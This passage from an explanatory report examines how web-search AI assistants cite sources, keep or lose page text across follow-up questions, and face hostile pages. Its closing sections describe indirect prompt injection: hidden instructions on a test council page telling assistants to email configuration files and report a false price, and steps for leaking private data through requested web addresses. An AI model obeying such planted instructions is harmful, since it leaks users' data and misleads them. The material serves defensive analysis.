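| Misattributed | 2 | The page has related content, but the claim belongs to another context | 6.1% | Yes |
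| Fabricated | 1 | The page does not contain the claim | 24.5% | Yes |

The headline rate of 30.6% is the sum of the last two rows. It leaves out claims that contradict the page, which is odd for a measure of fidelity. With amplified and contradicted claims included, 38.8% of citations lacked full support. However, "fabricated" is too strong a word for some cases, such as the true statements about YOLO, which received this label because the tutorial didn't contain them.

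A wrong answer can also pass all three tests. Suppose an assistant tells the resident that a second permit costs £60 and links to the 2025 newspaper article. The article contains the figure, so the answer scores 5 for fidelity. News reports score 4 as sources for simple facts, and at least 3 for suitability on every subject. The answer is a year out of date, but this lowers none of the scores.

#### GPT-5 and Claude Haiku

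Models with few fidelity failures tended to have many suitability failures, and the reverse.

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Scored citations per answer | Answers with at least one failure of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 5.8 | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 9.0 | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.7 | 94.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 11.4 | 94.0% |
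| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 6.8 | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 12.7 | 89.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 5.3 | 71.3% |

GPT-5 drew 41.8% of its citations from official bodies and 5.3% from blogs and social media, compared with 12.8% and 31.8% for Haiku. In one published case, Haiku cited a fitness app's blog when answering a medical question about exercising after giving blood. The page supported the claim but scored 1 for suitability.

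The fidelity comparison is probably unfair to GPT-5. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo and colleagues scored the last two sentences of the answer before each link. For Anthropic, they list the cited_text field as the scored text. According to Anthropic's documentation, that field contains an extract from the page, not a sentence from the answer. If they did use it, they compared text from the page with the same page, so Claude was almost certain to score well. In the blood-donation case, the scored text matches the blog almost word for word, which fits this explanation, although Claude could also have copied the sentence into its answer.

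If this is what happened, Claude's 12–13% is a rough measure of the method's error, because it counts how often the judge failed to find text in a page that had supplied it. The figure would then be weak evidence of how faithfully Claude summarises.

The two-sentence window may also lower the scores of the other companies' models. Suppose an answer gives the £84 fee with a link to the council's page, then the leased-car rule with a link to the PDF. When the judge scores the PDF, it receives both sentences, but the PDF supports only one. The instruction to concentrate on the main claim helps only if the judge picks the right one.

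Even without Claude, the two failure rates are inversely related, with a rank correlation of about −0.9 among the other eight models, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. But these models come from only four companies, and the contrast depends heavily on OpenAI's models, which often cite official sources and have high rates of fidelity failure.

#### Missing pages, different copies and one judge

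Seo and colleagues could fetch 231,105 of the 396,670 different addresses, or 58.3%. The addresses they fetched accounted for 63.2% of the citations. Fetching failed for 67.9% of forum and question-and-answer addresses, 55.0% of social media and blog addresses, and 19.6% of news addresses.

Including the missing pages could raise or lower the suitability rate. Many were forums and blogs, which score badly on medicine, law and finance, so the researchers call their failure rates lower bounds. But many others were PDFs, mostly research papers and official documents, which would have scored well. PDFs made up 16.8% of GPT-5's citations. The missing pages also give no evidence of whether the sentences that cited them were faithful.

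Dead links made up 14.4–15.5% of citations from Google's models and 2.1–5.0% from the other models. Google's links pass through a redirect, so some of the dead ones may be expired redirects rather than missing pages. Among the other models, GPT-5, for example, cited a US government climate assessment whose website had shut down in June 2025.

Even when the researchers fetched a page successfully, their text may have differed from the one the assistant used. The assistant might have worked from a snippet or an old copy, while the researchers loaded the live page in a browser and kept up to 50,000 characters. If the council raised its fee between the answer and the researchers' visit, an accurate report of the old page would look unfaithful. Conversely, the researchers' browser would run the script that loads the £84, so their copy could support a figure that the assistant had guessed.

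GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.5% of 200 fidelity judgements. That is good agreement, but the check used the fetched text and so couldn't detect differences between copies. One published case also suggests that the judge is too strict about arithmetic. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 had not died, and linked to a page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge labelled the claim fabricated, partly because the page doesn't contain the figure. But it does contain estimates of 921,000 deaths and 146.6 million infections:

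1 − 921,000 / 146,600,000 ≈ 0.994

GPT-5's figure follows directly from the page. Nobody has counted how many other "fabricated" claims are correct calculations, so 24.5% should be read as the share of claims the judge couldn't find on the page.

#### Medicine, law and finance

Suitability failures were more common on medicine, law and finance (38.3%) than on other subjects (21.1%). Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules. No source can score below 3 on shopping and travel, everyday life, or social and professional matters, so citations on those subjects can't fail. Excluding those subjects raises the 21.1% rate to about 31% and narrows the gap from 17 points to about seven.

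#### How much the provider explains

Seo and colleagues write that differences between providers explain 88–96% of the variance in citation quality. These percentages refer only to differences among the ten models. The paper divides those into differences between companies and differences between models from the same company. The company accounted for 88.3% of the differences in fidelity, 96.1% in suitability and 96.5% in alignment.

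This calculation leaves out the variation between individual citations from the same model, which is most of the total. The published standard deviations imply that the provider explains only about 7% of the variation in fidelity and 4% in suitability. The choice of provider changes the odds of getting a good link, but it is a weak guide to whether a given link is good.

The researchers think the search systems cause most of the differences between providers, since models from one company share a search tool and cite similar types of site. That is plausible for suitability. For fidelity, the format of the citations could also explain the differences, because the researchers scored different text for different companies. Perplexity's two models also differ widely on fidelity, at 34.1% for Sonar and 18.0% for Sonar Reasoning Pro, so the model clearly matters too. The study didn't test different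 models on the same search results, which would separate the effect of the model from that of the search system.

#### How many answers contain a bad citation

The abstract puts the share of users who encounter at least one misleading citation at up to 96%, but the body puts it at up to 90%. The detailed results support the higher figure as a share of answers, not of users. Depending on the model, between 71.3% and 96.1% of answers contained at least one citation that failed on at least one of the three scores.

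An answer with more links has more chances to fail. Sonnet and Haiku had similar failure rates per citation, but Sonnet gave more than twice as many citations per answer, and 89.5% of its answers had at least one failure, compared with 71.3% of Haiku's. This per-answer measure counts a blog link on a minor point the same as a made-up medical claim, and it penalises assistants for citing generously, even when the extra links are useful.

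### Two studies of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues and Agnoli and colleagues both tested whether the pages cited in AI Overviews support them, and their results are far apart.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period (2026) | 13 March to 21 April | 16 to 18 September |
| Questions | 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an overview | 3,611 health questions, of which 96.4% produced an overview |
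| Text checked | 98,020 single-fact claims | 12,175 statements with citations |
| Checked against | All the pages cited in the overview | The pages cited for the statement |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, a model trained to verify claims |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 43.3% after correction for the checker's errors |

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that they asked harder questions and used a different checker. Harder questions explain only a little of the difference. In their data, before correction, 52.2% of statements were supported for the simplest questions and 46.3% for the most complex. Xu and colleagues also had a health category, where 94.8% of claims were supported, but it contained only 74 overviews.

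The size of the unit being checked probably matters more. Xu and colleagues split each overview into single facts, about 13 on average. Agnoli and colleagues split each one into about seven longer statements, and could score only about half of those statements against a cited page. If each fact had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, a statement with three facts would contain at least one unsupported fact about 30% of the time. Checking against all the cited pages is also more lenient, because a claim can pass even when Google attached the wrong link to it.

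The 11.0% probably overstates the share of single facts that are unsupported. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the pages had changed by the time the researchers fetched them. The checker matched human reviewers on 98 of 100 claims, but the software that split up the overviews missed about 17% of the facts in them.

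Agnoli and colleagues' estimate is less certain. Their checker was stricter than people, so they corrected its raw figure from 47.1% of statements supported to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. They also excluded statements if the pages they could read gave no support and another page wouldn't load. Some of those statements were probably unsupported, so the true share of supported statements may be lower. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements in the overviews. A fidelity score can't cover these claims, and readers have no cited source to check.

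The two studies agree more closely on source quality than they seem to, since in both the first few search results were at least as good as the sources cited in overviews. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews had higher credibility ratings than Google's first page as a whole (0.73 against 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the top three results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources (0.75 against 0.74). Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with only the top five results and found that ordinary search did slightly better on four of six quality criteria. Overviews drew more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD, while the top results included more academic and government sites.

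Agnoli and colleagues found no correlation between the share of a health overview's statements that had support and the overview's score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%. The model may be answering largely from memory, or the cited pages may be incomplete or out of date. Telling these explanations apart would require giving the same model the same questions with search turned off.

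For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim. An example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A citation to a page with the same bad advice would pass a fidelity check.

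## Answering follow-up questions from pages already read

The Harnwick resident now knows that a second permit costs £84 and asks, "What if the car is leased?" A language model retains nothing from one reply to the next, so it can use only the text that software places in its context with the new question. Often the developer's program stores the conversation and resends all of it with each new message. OpenAI also lets a program send only the new message and an identifier for the previous response, and OpenAI's servers supply the rest. Either way, the model may receive much less text than it had when it wrote the first answer.

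### What can remain after the first answer

In the earlier walkthrough, the assistant opened the PDF only after the resident asked about leasing. The table shows how the follow-up could have gone if the assistant had read both the council's page and the PDF before stating the fee.

| What remains in the context | Can the model answer? | Must it fetch the PDF again? | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
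| The full text of both documents | Yes | No, unless the PDF has changed | "It costs £84," if the model overlooks page 9 |
| Passages chosen for the first question | Only if they include the leasing rule | Usually | "The same rules apply to leased cars." |
| An intermediate summary: "£84 a year from April 2026" | No | Yes, with a new question | "The council's documents don't mention leased cars." |
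| The assistant's first answer and its link | No | Yes | "A leased car also costs £84." |
| A placeholder where the PDF's text used to be | No | Yes | "You'll need to show your lease agreement." |
| A summary of the whole conversation | Only if it includes the rule | Usually | "£84 covers any car you keep at home." |

Fetching the PDF again would fix every row except the first, where the text is already there. But the model may not detect that it needs to, especially when it has a fluent one-line summary, which doesn't show that anything is missing the way a placeholder does.

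### Designs that keep the page text

Anthropic's search tool keeps its results available across turns if the developer sends each result's encrypted content back unchanged. Anthropic then restores the results to Claude's context. If the encrypted content is missing or altered, the request fails with status 400. A program that saved only the text of each reply would presumably avoid this error, but Claude would no longer have the pages.

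Fetched pages can also stay in the conversation. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to analyse a research paper and then asks what methodology the paper uses. The program has added the first reply, including the paper's text, to the conversation, so Claude can answer without fetching the paper again. The example also uses prompt caching, in which the servers reuse their processing of text they have already received. This saves time and money but doesn't check whether the page has changed.

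Without prompt caching, keeping pages in context gets expensive. A 2,500-token page that stays in context for ten more turns adds 25,000 tokens of input, and a 125,000-token paper adds 1.25 million.

Other designs keep less of each page. If dynamic filtering has discarded a line, answering a question about it requires another fetch or search. In Claude Code, the main model receives only a small model's answer about each page, and *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* reports that the search tool passes on only titles and addresses. A follow-up question in Claude Code will therefore usually need a new fetch, though the fetch tool may reuse its recent copy of the page.

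*T-Search* (2026) describes a system that searches in up to five rounds of about 32,000 tokens each. Before each new round, the model chooses which passages to save, gives a reason for each, lists the parts of the question that remain unresolved and writes a summary. The software then discards the rest of the search record. This suits a hard question that stays the same, but passages saved for a question about fees may well not cover a follow-up about leased cars.

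### Clearing and compaction

When a conversation grows too long, software can clear old tool results or replace old turns with a summary, which developers call compaction.

| Method | Default trigger | What the software removes | What the model still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clearing | 100,000 tokens | The oldest tool results | The three latest results, its earlier calls and placeholders |
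| Anthropic, compaction on its servers | 150,000 tokens | Everything before the summary | The summary |
| Anthropic, compaction in the developer's program | 100,000 tokens | The whole history | A summary of about 2,000–3,000 tokens in Anthropic's example |
| OpenAI, compaction on its servers | Set by the developer | Earlier context | An encrypted item, sometimes with other earlier items |

Anthropic's *Context editing* justifies clearing older results on the grounds that Claude no longer needs them after processing them. That is reasonable for a single task with a fixed goal, but in a conversation the next question may concern a part of the page that didn't matter before. Developers can exempt web search from clearing. They can also give Claude a memory tool, so that it is warned as the limit approaches and can save important information to files.

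The evidence for clearing comes from long tasks. Anthropic reported that in a 100-turn web search test, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have run out of context. In a separate internal test on search tasks, clearing improved performance by 29%, or by 39% with the memory tool. These are the company's own results, but Xia and colleagues also found that accuracy rose when they deleted old tool results. Neither group measured how well a model answers a user's later question about a deleted page.

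Clearing can also mislead a developer who investigates a wrong answer, because it happens on Anthropic's servers while the developer's program keeps the full history. The developer's record could contain the leasing rule even though Claude had only a placeholder. The response does list how many tool uses and tokens the servers cleared.

Compaction is riskier for exact details. Anthropic says it is less suitable for tasks that require precise recall of early parts of the conversation. The standard summary instruction, given in Anthropic's *Compaction*, is to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't specifically mention fees, conditions or page addresses.

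Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes options that reduce the damage. A developer can keep the latest turns word for word or write a different instruction, such as one to preserve every price, date, condition and web address. OpenAI describes its compacted item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so a developer can't read it to check whether it kept the leasing rule.

The version that runs in the developer's program can also compact too early after web searches. In Anthropic's example, the software counts 334,400 tokens, but 270,000 come from repeated internal reads of stored text. The actual context might be only 63,000 tokens, well below the trigger. Anthropic advises against this version for programs that rely heavily on its web tools.

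In its online cookbook for developers, Anthropic recommends clearing for large results that the model can fetch again, compaction for long conversations, and memory for information that must last between sessions.

### What the consumer apps don't disclose

These methods are options for developers. For the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps, providers don't publish whether a page's full text, a few passages or only the answer carries over to the next question. They also don't publish exactly when an app clears or compacts a conversation with web results, what the summary must preserve, or what makes the app fetch a page again. Outside tests can reveal some of this, as RESONEO's did for the age of ChatGPT's stored copies, but they can't show everything in the model's context.

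### When the summary lacks the detail

Compaction has to decide what matters before anyone has asked the next question. *KVMem* (2026) expresses the problem with two different histories, *H*₁ and *H*₂, and a compaction method *C*:

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂

If one version of Harnwick's PDF required a letter for leased cars and another barred leased cars, both could be summarised as "Second permit: £84 from April 2026". A model with only that line couldn't tell which version it had read, so it couldn't reliably answer the follow-up without fetching the PDF. A longer summary would be less likely to lose such details, but it still could.

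*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how compaction affects unfinished tasks. It used tasks that an agent had solved in all three trial runs, including 79 difficult web-search questions and 96 programming tasks. Partway through a successful run, one of 12 models compressed the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the original run had left. The table shows the average success rates.

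| Point at which compaction happened | Search | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| Halfway | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 34.6% | 86.1% |

On search tasks the best summariser, Claude Opus 5, reached 62.0%, and the average was about 43%. The researchers think results differ between search and programming tasks because a programming agent can reread the files it has changed. A search agent's findings exist mostly in its context, and it has more of them to lose late in the run.

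The limit on actions makes the loss look larger than it would be in a chat, where an assistant can usually search again. Some runs might also have failed with the full history, since a new attempt can need more steps than the recorded one. The summaries were not unusually short, since ten per cent of the search histories came to roughly 800 to 2,900 tokens, similar to the summary in Anthropic's example, which replaced about 100,000 tokens. These results come from web search, but from single long questions with no follow-up from a user.

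*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found much less harm. For two models with context windows of a million tokens, starting compaction anywhere from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens made no meaningful difference. The paper attributes this to most tests having a fixed goal, no user input along the way, and files that the agent can read again. Compaction could still remove rules that existed only in the context, or a resident's early remark that the car is leased. An assistant can reread a web page as it would a file, as long as the page's address survives and its contents stay the same.

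### Reusing a page or fetching it again

Reusing text is sensible when it covers the new question and is recent enough. Rules about who can apply for a permit may stay the same for years, but a fee can change overnight. If the resident asked on 31 March and returned to the same conversation on 2 April, the stored text would still give £60. A developer could tell Claude to check the retrieval time that comes with each page and fetch prices again after a set period.

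A new fetch can return the same old text from Anthropic's cache. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of its newer fetch documentation, describes a setting called use_cache that lets developers refuse stored copies. Anthropic advises doing so only when the user explicitly wants fresh content or the source changes quickly. A user who types "check again" doesn't change the setting unless the developer's program responds to such requests.

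Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes this problem with a question about limits in the messaging service Slack. Claude kept giving limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters, while Slack's documentation gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude linked to the right page, and neither changing the model nor asking it to investigate again helped. The writer attributes this to a stored copy of the page, which is likely but unproven. If that is right, the repeated checks all used the same old text and added no evidence.

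Two further rules can block a second fetch. Claude can open only addresses that came from the user or an earlier result, so it may have to search for the PDF again if compaction leaves the address only in Claude's own summary. PDFs and images already in the conversation also count towards a request's size limits, so if a resident has discussed several long documents, fetching one more PDF could fail with the error content_too_large. Removing an old document lets the fetch succeed.

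### When the topic shifts

Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude can have a reason to search when a follow-up concerns a current price, and a reason not to if the page is already in the conversation. If the resident then asks "And how do I appeal a parking fine?", the permit documents are still in the context and may mention fines in passing. A model could piece together an answer from them or from memory when it should search for the council's appeals page.

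Searching again may also bring back the same pages. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs by the search agent Tongyi-DeepResearch, in which each search returned ten results. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new at the second search, 6.6 at the third and only 3.9 from the eighth on. The agent's queries were far more alike within a run than between runs. The searches in each run all served one question, so a real change of subject should bring more new pages. But a model that carries too many old words into its query, such as "Harnwick second resident permit fee parking fine appeal", could find the permit page again.

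Follow-ups also contain words that make sense only in context. If the first answer listed prices for a first permit, a second permit and a visitor book, then "Does the second one cover a leased car?" probably means the second permit. If the answer also linked to two documents, it might mean the second document. The model has to settle this before it writes a query, because searching for "the second one" won't return useful results. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that models often fail to connect a message to earlier turns or to work out what a user has left unsaid. That finding is about conversation in general and doesn't provide an error rate for web assistants. Compaction could make the problem worse if it replaces the list with a summary in a different order.

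### Building on a wrong first answer

If the first answer wrongly gave £60 a year and the resident then asked "What's that per month?", the model would reply £5 instead of £7. The arithmetic is correct, and nothing would prompt the model to search again unless it treated its earlier answer as possibly wrong.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared how models perform when they receive an instruction all at once and when they receive it over several turns. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, and split each into pieces that together contained the same information. A model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 90% with the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces.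 Performance fell even in two-turn conversations.

In one of the researchers' examples, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour. A model that answers at that point will answer three hours. The last piece of information is that two melt every 15 minutes, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The researchers found that models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on their own wrong attempts.

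The size of the drop depends on how it is calculated. Going from 90% to 65% is a relative fall of 28%, but the paper also gives average falls of 35% and 39%. To check that the splitting itself did no damage, the researchers included a version with all the pieces in one message. They also inspected several hundred conversations by hand and found simulation errors that hurt the model in under 2% of them.

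None of these tasks involved reading web pages, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. In the tests, the later pieces of information were also needed to solve the original problem, while the leased-car question is a new request. The results are therefore better evidence for a case where the resident first asked, "Can I get a second permit, and what will I need?" A model that answered without asking about the car would have to revise its answer when it learned about the lease.

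Later researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models fail because they misjudge what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. Their method for correcting this reduced the losses considerably. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to give the same answers when information arrives gradually as when they have it all at once. The models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. Both results suggest that training or design can fix much of the problem, but neither study tested assistants that read the web.

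Evidence from web search suggests that summaries can also make mistakes persist. In CompAct-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that summaries sometimes presented tentative findings as settled. This error appeared in 56.7% of the failures in which the agent stopped too early and 46.0% of those in which it ran out of actions. For the permit, "a 2025 article gives £60, not yet confirmed" could become "the fee is £60". When a summary left out something critical, the agent repeated earlier work more often, by 18.2 percentage points. Repeating work wastes time but can recover the right fee.

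*Search Arena* (2025) released 24,000 conversations between users and models with web search, including real follow-up questions, along with 12,000 votes for the answers users preferred. Users may prefer a wrong answer, so the votes alone can't show how often follow-ups fail. None of the studies here combines a web lookup, a new question from the user and a loss of earlier page text, so the error rate for cases like the leased car is unknown.

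### Citing a page that is no longer there

After clearing or compaction, a link can remain in the conversation when the text that supported it is gone. The assistant might repeat the council's web address from its first answer and attach it to a new claim, "Leased cars follow the same rules". The new citation looks trustworthy because the page is real and supported the earlier claim about the fee. A bare link that the model copies from its own earlier reply has no extract to check, unlike one of Anthropic's citations.

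When someone later checks an answer against the live page, a lucky guess can pass and an accurate report of an older version of the page can fail. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to save the text the model had when it wrote each answer, as well as the links.

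## Pages written to mislead or instruct the assistant

Some failures happen because someone wrote a page to cause them. A page can contain instructions that its author wants the assistant to obey, which is called indirect prompt injection. It can contain false or promotional content and be designed so that assistants find and cite it. It can also get the assistant to leak private information from a conversation by putting that information in the address of the next page the assistant requests. A defence against one of these problems may not stop the others.

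### Instructions inside a page

When an assistant answers a question, software joins the provider's instructions, the user's message and the text of any fetched pages into one sequence of tokens. Providers insert markers where the user's turn or a tool's result begins, but the markers are themselves tokens, and the model only learns in training to treat the text after them differently. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, traces prompt injection to this shared sequence, but slightly overstates the case by claiming that nothing in it sets the developer's orders apart from ordinary text. An email program can display the words "delete everything" without deleting anything, because it never runs the body of a message as a command. A language model has no such barrier. It processes a sentence in a web page in the same way as a sentence from its user, and may act on either.

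Kai Greshake and colleagues named the attack in 2023 and demonstrated it on the chat feature that Microsoft had just added to Bing. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that ChatGPT's search tool was vulnerable too, according to Blockchain News. Those products could do little except write replies, but many assistants can now send email, run programs and make purchases, so obeying a malicious instruction can do much more damage. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found real websites with hidden text intended to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

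*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections that Saxton published in September 2026. The page was much like Harnwick's permit page and listed an annual subscription of £52. It contained six instructions for any assistant that read it. Five told the assistant to write a file, run a command, create a task, email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address and start another agent. The last was to tell Saxton that the subscription was free.

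Saxton put one instruction in a visible note addressed to AI assistants and hid the others, for example in white text on a white background. Text extractors ignore styling, so four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary page text. The extractors dropped only the two placed in a code comment and an image description. RESONEO found that ChatGPT's converter keeps image descriptions, so it might let through a fifth instruction.

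An injected instruction can look harmless. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, asked Claude and OpenAI's Codex for worked answers to a PDF algebra quiz with five visible questions. The file also contained a sixth problem, which software could extract but nobody could see on the page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the sixth problem anyway. The result was harmless, but the hidden text had changed the task, and a filter that looks for threats or suspicious commands would probably not flag an algebra problem. Howard tested only two assistants on one quiz, which is enough to show that this can happen but not how often.

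Users may not discover that an assistant has followed an attacker's instructions on a web page, because most read only the final reply, and the attacker can also instruct the model to leave the action out.

### Pages built to be found and cited

A page can mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions. Suppose a company sets up a site called Harnwick Parking Permits, charges £120 to pass applications on to the council, and presents that price as the cost of a second permit. An assistant that answers £120 and cites the site has reported the page accurately, so the answer would pass a check of whether the cited page supports it. Training a model to ignore instructions in pages wouldn't help either, because this page contains none.

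The best evidence on such pages concerns software recommendations. Trellner Research's *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026) describes a test on 2 September in which two Perplexity models each recommended five products per category in 380 categories of software. The answers contained 7,534 citations. Three of the cited sites, wifitalents.com, worldmetrics.org and gitnux.org, had together published 215,128 machine-generated buying guides. The sites appear to belong to one operation, since they share a page template and a pair of network servers, and their blogs are about one another. Two of them have home pages titled "Facts & Grounding Page". Grounding means supplying a model with retrieved documents, so the title makes more sense to people who build AI search than to someone choosing software.

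The three sites received 181 citations, 2.4% of the total, in 41 categories. The marketing blog of Guideflow, which sells interactive product demos, had about a hundredth as many pages (2,176 distinct posts) but received 194 citations in 96 categories, more than the research firm Gartner. Guideflow competes in none of the categories, and Trellner Research finds nothing deceptive in its blog.

These counts overstate the amount of evidence. Each model returned exactly 3,767 citations, with almost the same split between popular and obscure sites, and Guideflow's 194 citations point to only 96 addresses. The two models therefore probably drew on largely the same search results. The test also covered only Perplexity. Trellner Research found that 59.8% of citations went to sites outside the 100,000 most visited, but low traffic is weak evidence of bad content, since a small council's website would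 fall into the same group.

Companies also write ranked lists that include their own products. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* tested Google Search and five AI products with 18,084 software questions. Between 34% and 47% of the cited lists were self-promotional. Of these, 87% ranked the publisher's own product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection. The self-promotional share ranged from 12% to 76% across software categories. Among the pages Perplexity had found, position in the search results and useful editorial features mattered more for citation than promotional language did.

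Lists in which companies rank themselves may influence AI assistants' answers. Rijo (2026), in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*, reports an analysis of 10,000 addresses cited by AI assistants. When an answer cited a company's own list, it mentioned the company 39% of the time, compared with 19% otherwise. The share of answers that recommended the company rose only from 4% to 7%. Part of this gain may be unrelated to the list, since a search is more likely to return a company's page when the company suits the question.

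A site can also show assistants a different page from the one it shows people, for example by checking the user agent. Someone who follows the link then sees a harmless page and can't tell what the model read. The cloaking study described earlier compared the two versions and found few sites that tried to steer models, but an attacker might target only one company's bot or a few questions.

### Private data in a web address

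A web address can carry information as well as a location. If a resident looks up a street on Harnwick's site, the browser might request an address like this:

```
https://harnwick.example/permits?street=mill-lane
```

The server receives the whole address, including the street, and usually records it. Requesting a page therefore also sends a message to whoever runs the site. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

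1. The conversation contains something private, such as the resident's home address or the text of an email.
2. The assistant reads a page whose hidden instructions lead the model to request an address on the attacker's site with the private detail added to it.
3. The fetch tool sends the request, and the attacker reads the detail in the server's log.

The attack succeeds even if the requested page is blank, and the user may see only a failed fetch. Anthropic warns developers that site owners may keep whatever Claude's requests contain, and advises them to use the fetch tool only in trusted environments or with information that isn't sensitive.

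Anthropic's main protection is the rule that Claude can open only addresses already in the conversation. The fetch tool refuses any address that the model has just composed. It accepts addresses from tools that the developer runs, but not from Anthropic's code-running tool, so the model can't get around the rule by writing a program that prints an address. Because software enforces the rule, it works even when a page has completely misled the model.

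The rule also blocks some useful requests. Suppose Harnwick lists its permit zones over several pages, and the resident's street is on the second. A person could change "page=1" to "page=2" in the address bar, but Claude can open the second page only if its address has already appeared, typically as a link on the first. Converters that discard menus may discard that link too, since a row of page numbers looks much like a menu. A form that builds an address from a street name causes the same difficulty, because Claude can't construct the address itself. The user can paste in the missing address, or the developer can supply a list of addresses in advance.

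Some data can still leak. Anthropic acknowledges a remaining risk without explaining it in detail, and one source is probably the choice of link. If an attacker's page offers *N* links, all of them are permitted, and the one that the model opens can convey up to

log₂ *N* bits

of information. With 1,000 links that is about 10 bits, roughly a three-digit number. This is far less than a whole email, but it adds up over repeated requests. Anthropic suggests limiting the number of fetches, for which it sets no default, or the sites that Claude may open. The rule also applies only to fetching. An assistant that can send email could leak the same data that way.

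### Defences and what each leaves open

Two of Saxton's instructions, to email the configuration files and to report that the subscription was free, show why no single defence is enough.

| Defence | Instruction to email private files | Instruction to report a false price |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore instructions in pages | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| A classifier that looks for attacks | Fails if the classifier detects it | Fails if the classifier detects it |
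| A separate reading model without tools | Fails, unless the reader passes the instruction on | Can succeed |
| Domain limits | Fails if the page is on an excluded site | Fails if the page is on an excluded site |
| User confirmation before an action | Fails if the user notices and refuses | Can succeed |
| Withholding private data | Fails, with no files to send | Can succeed |

Training is the broadest defence, but it only makes an assistant less likely to obey a page's instructions. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains models to treat text inside a marked block as data. It tests this on two public benchmarks, one with attacks in the text of ordinary language tasks and the other with attacks in the results of an agent's tools. The attacks range from a plain inserted request to combinations of several tricks, such as a false sign that the original task is finished.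 A model trained on known tricks may still fail against a new one.

Classifiers are separate programs that examine the page, or what the model is about to do, and block anything that looks like an attack. They can miss attacks with unfamiliar wording and block harmless pages, such as a news article about prompt injection. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Anthropic includes this fallback in its injection tests, so some of the measured resistance may come from the older model.

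According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft strengthens the system prompt, isolates untrusted text with a technique called spotlighting, and runs detection software called Prompt Shields. It has also developed FIDES, which uses information flow control. Software outside the model tracks where information came from and blocks actions that break a fixed rule. This gives a firmer guarantee than training, but only for actions the rules cover.

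Claude Code uses a separate model to read web pages and pass only an answer about the page to the main model. If a page takes over the reading model, that model can't send email or run a command. But it can still return a false price, and its answer could also carry the attacker's instruction to the main model.

Domain limits block pages from unknown sites and requests to an attacker's server. They help little if an approved site lets strangers post comments. Lookalike addresses can also cause mistakes. Anthropic gives the example of amazon.com with a Cyrillic letter in place of the first "a". The two addresses look identical, so Anthropic recommends that developers use ASCII characters in their domain lists where possible.

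User confirmation lets a person check an action before the assistant takes it. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's Safe Url detects when a request would send conversation data to a third party, then either shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for approval, or blocks the request. A resident who sees their home address in a request to an unknown site can easily refuse. But people who get many such prompts may start approving them without reading them, and no prompt appears when the only harm is that the assistant tells the user the wrong fee.

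Withholding private data from an assistant that reads web pages is the most dependable way to prevent leaks, because the assistant can't reveal data it never received. Developers can do this by having one assistant read the web and another read the user's email. But then neither can answer a question that needs both, such as whether the permit rules on the council's page apply to the car in an emailed lease agreement.

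### Attack success rates in 2026

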